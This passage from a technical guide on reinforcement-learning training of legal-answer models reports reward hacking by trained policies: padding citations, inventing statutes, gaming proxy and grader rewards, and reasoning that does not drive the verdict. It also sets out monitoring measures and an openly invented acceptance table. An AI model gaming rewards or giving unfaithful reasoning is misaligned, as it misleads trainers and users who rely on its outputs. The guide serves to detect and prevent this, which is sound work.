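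The schedule did limit the citation padding that Hu and colleagues found with ordinary GRPO. When the reward for real statutes was the only auxiliary reward, the scheduled version averaged 4.27 citations per answer, about a third as many as with ordinary GRPO. It also scored slightly higher for applying the right statutes (0.681 against 0.669).

However, once the program stops that reward, nothing directly penalises an invented statute. The schedule is better suited to format and style, which a policy may retain after the reward stops. A trainer who mainly wants to prevent unsupported claims should keep the citation check on as a gate, in a form that the policy can't exploit through repetition. Repeating the discarded steps can also increase the number of training steps by up to 80%.

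*Rubric Dropout* uses a simpler method, which ignores a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. All answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria. Late in training, a stronger grader scored an eight-billion-parameter model up to 7.0 points higher on science questions and up to 2.0 points higher on medical ones than it did without the method. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the method. A legal rubric should keep the penalty for false authority at every step.

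### Measures to watch during training

The reward can rise without the policy improving, so a trainer needs a second measure. In *Better Call Reward*, the experiment that rewarded citations, jargon and length, Sahoo and Shenk tracked a "true reward" that played no part in training. It was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. They compared it with the proxy reward in two ways.

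The simpler comparison is a rolling correlation over a window of 128:

correlation = covariance of proxy and true reward / (standard deviation of proxy × standard deviation of true reward)

A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlation finished at −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero because, with 128 independent answers, chance alone can easily produce values between about −0.17 and 0.17. It was also near zero for most of the run, which suggests that the reward was a poor guide from the start. A more useful version would compare answers to the same question, because GRPO trains on those comparisons.

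Their other measure, the regret gap, compares how far the two rewards have risen since the start:

regret gap = rise in proxy reward − α × rise in true reward

The number α is how much the proxy normally rises when the true reward rises by one point. Sahoo and Shenk estimated it from the first tenth of training. For example, if the proxy rose by 0.2 and the true reward by 0.1 in that period, α would be 2. If the proxy's total rise later reached 1.0 while the true reward's was still 0.1, the gap would be 1.0 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. In the actual run, the gap finished at 1.097.

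This calculation assumes that the two rewards rise together at first, but in this run accuracy was already falling during the first tenth of training. Plotting the two rewards on one chart would have given a clearer warning without that assumption.

### Warnings that failed

A warning score has to measure something that the training reward doesn't. Sahoo and Shenk also designed a "confidence theater" score to detect answers that merely look lawyerly, but it combined citations, jargon and length, the same features that the training rewarded. The score therefore rose whenever the policy earned more reward.

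Its formula was also flawed because it compared an answer's length with a tenth of the average length. An ordinary answer of 108 words with average citations and jargon therefore already scored about 0.90 out of 1, and extra citations barely affected the score. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 during training, and by the end nearly every answer was close to the maximum.

Their other check, for plausible citations, tested whether the volume, page and year fell within set ranges, or whether each party's name had at least three letters. Even the garbled case names from the trained policy passed. The average score was still only 0.107, because answers without a citation scored 0. A reader could easily mistake this low average for a high rate of false citations.

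The check would also reject some real cases, because it accepts volume numbers only up to 600. *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, for example, is in volume 995 of the Federal Reporter's second series. A trainer who wants to know whether a case exists has to look it up.

### Better warning signs

Checking answers with a second grading model gives a more reliable warning that training is going wrong. *Rubric Dropout* describes a model trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training grader kept rising to 72%. Consistent strictness would make the stronger grader's scores lower throughout, but it wouldn't explain the fall. The stronger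 grader cost about 20 times as much per token, so it is affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every training answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal that needs no grader. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the program then measures how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

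The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In four training runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the score from a panel of three strong graders, and the gap and the score peaked within 100 steps of each other. With weak graders, the gap stopped improving partway through training, although the training score kept rising. The gap can't reveal faults that the rubric leaves out.

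Simple counts are also worth recording. The share of answers with an answer line would have revealed the collapse in the experiment by Sahoo and Shenk, and the number of citations per answer would have revealed the padding that Hu and colleagues found. A trainer who uses a gate should also track how many groups have no answer that passes it.

### Testing the finished model

The final test should use a grader that had no role in training. Lee and colleagues did this with LEGIT, but Hu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro both for two of the training rewards and for the final comparison of reasoning. In that comparison, their model beat DeepSeek-R1 for helpfulness on 70% of questions, compared with 18% for the original Qwen3-8B. Their model may have learned during training to produce some of the features that Gemini scores highly, so part of this gain could be an artefact.

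To check Gemini's judgements, Hu and colleagues asked three annotators with legal training to compare 500 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each answer. Gemini's choices matched the annotators' combined verdict 84% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators preferred the trained model, which would have been more useful.

An independent grader can be fooled too, so part of the test should not depend on one. A program can look up every citation in a database, and a lawyer can check any it doesn't find. Lawyers can then read a sample of the cited passages to see whether they support the claims.

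The results should include precision (the share of claims that have support), coverage and abstention. Suppose that before training, a model makes ten claims about a case, of which eight have support, and addresses six of the eight issues on a lawyer's list. After training, it makes four claims, all supported, and addresses three issues. Precision has risen from 80% to 100%, but coverage has fallen from 75% to 38%. A model can also raise its precision by declining the hardest questions.

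The test should also include an area of law that the training data left out. For example, a policy trained on tenancy disputes could be tested on questions about employment contracts. This matters because supervised fine-tuning in the Thai study improved citations on general financial law but worsened them on tax. Hu and colleagues tested their method on American as well as Chinese law, but this was not a clean test of transfer because they had prepared about 36,000 training examples of case law.

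Blind review by lawyers can catch problems that nobody thought to measure, but reviewers have weaknesses too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studied how people read a model's reasoning about moral questions. Readers noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they found an error. Lawyers may do better, but the test shouldn't rely on that. It could give reviewers a list of the issues an answer must address and hide the conclusion until they have marked the reasoning. It could also include a few answers with a necessary step removed, to measure how many of these omissions reviewers catch.

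### Whether the reasoning leads to the answer

A model can write a sound legal argument that had little to do with how it reached its answer. When that happens, a lawyer who checks the argument learns little about how the model will decide the next case. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested for this in *Cited but Not Consulted* by keeping the facts of a case and changing the law. In European Court of Human Rights cases, they asked whether the facts violated Article 8, on private life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, on torture.

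Seven models tested on four legal tasks named the right authority in 67% to 100% of answers. Their verdicts changed with the law much less often, in 30% to 77% of cases on the tasks from the European Court and the US Supreme Court. An unchanged verdict is not necessarily an error, because two articles can lead to the same verdict. In five of the models, rewording the question without changing the law altered 14% to 23% of verdicts on the Article 8 and Article 3 cases, so some of the changes were probably due to instability rather than the change in law.

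The lowest figures, 0% to 22%, came from CaseHOLD and are weaker evidence, because the researchers replaced only the name of the cited case, with "Doe v. Roe". A model could reasonably choose the same holding from the unchanged text around it.

One of the seven models was a reproduction of LEGAL∆, which rewards reasoning that raises the model's confidence in a correct answer. On the first pair of European articles, the reproduction changed its verdict in 33% of cases, compared with 31% for the general model Qwen3-14B. This comparison provides no evidence that the reward made verdicts depend more on the law. However, with 30 cases for each model, the margins of error are almost 20 percentage points, and the reproduction may differ from the original.

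Reinforcement learning may weaken the link between reasoning and answer. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserted flawed reasoning into the outputs of 12 open models and let them continue. It counted an output as faithful if the reasoning and answer were consistent both with and without the insertion, and the insertion changed the reasoning, the answer or both. About half of the outputs failed, though failures were less common on legal questions than on mathematics and code. Within families of related models, adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning could lower faithfulness even when accuracy did not fall. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites another study in which training on checkable rewards lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

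A trainer can adapt the method of Sadhu and colleagues to the deposit case. One prompt contains section 13 as it stands, a second removes the exception for a reasonable excuse, and a third triples the debt. Without the exception, the landlord owes another 1,000 however ill they were. With tripling, a landlord without an excuse owes another 2,000. A policy that gives the same answer to all three prompts isn't using the text it was given. Kang and colleagues' test checks the same thing by changing one decisive fact instead of the law.

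### An illustrative acceptance table

The pass marks below are invented. Real ones would depend on what the model is for, and the trainer should choose them before opening the test set.

| Test | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|
| Citations exist, according to a database and a lawyer's check of those not found | Fewer than 0.5% are false |
| Claims have support, according to lawyers who read the sources | At least 95%, and no lower than before training |
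| Answers cover the issues on a lawyer's list | At least 85%, and no lower than before training |
| The model declines questions that the file settles | No more than 5% |
| The model says so when the file leaves a point open | At least 80% |
| A grader not used in training also finds an improvement | At least half the gain that the training grader reports |
| The model handles an area of law left out of training | No measure falls by more than 2 points |
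| The answer changes when a decisive fact or rule changes | At least 90% of cases where the law requires it |
| Lawyers compare answers from before and after training without knowing which is which | They prefer the trained model in at least 60% of pairs |

These marks require fairly large samples. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of citations are false, a tester would need to check about 600 citations and find none false. If several come from the same answer, the tester needs more, because an answer with one false citation is more likely to contain others. In the blind comparison, a 60% preference across 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it only just rules out an even split.
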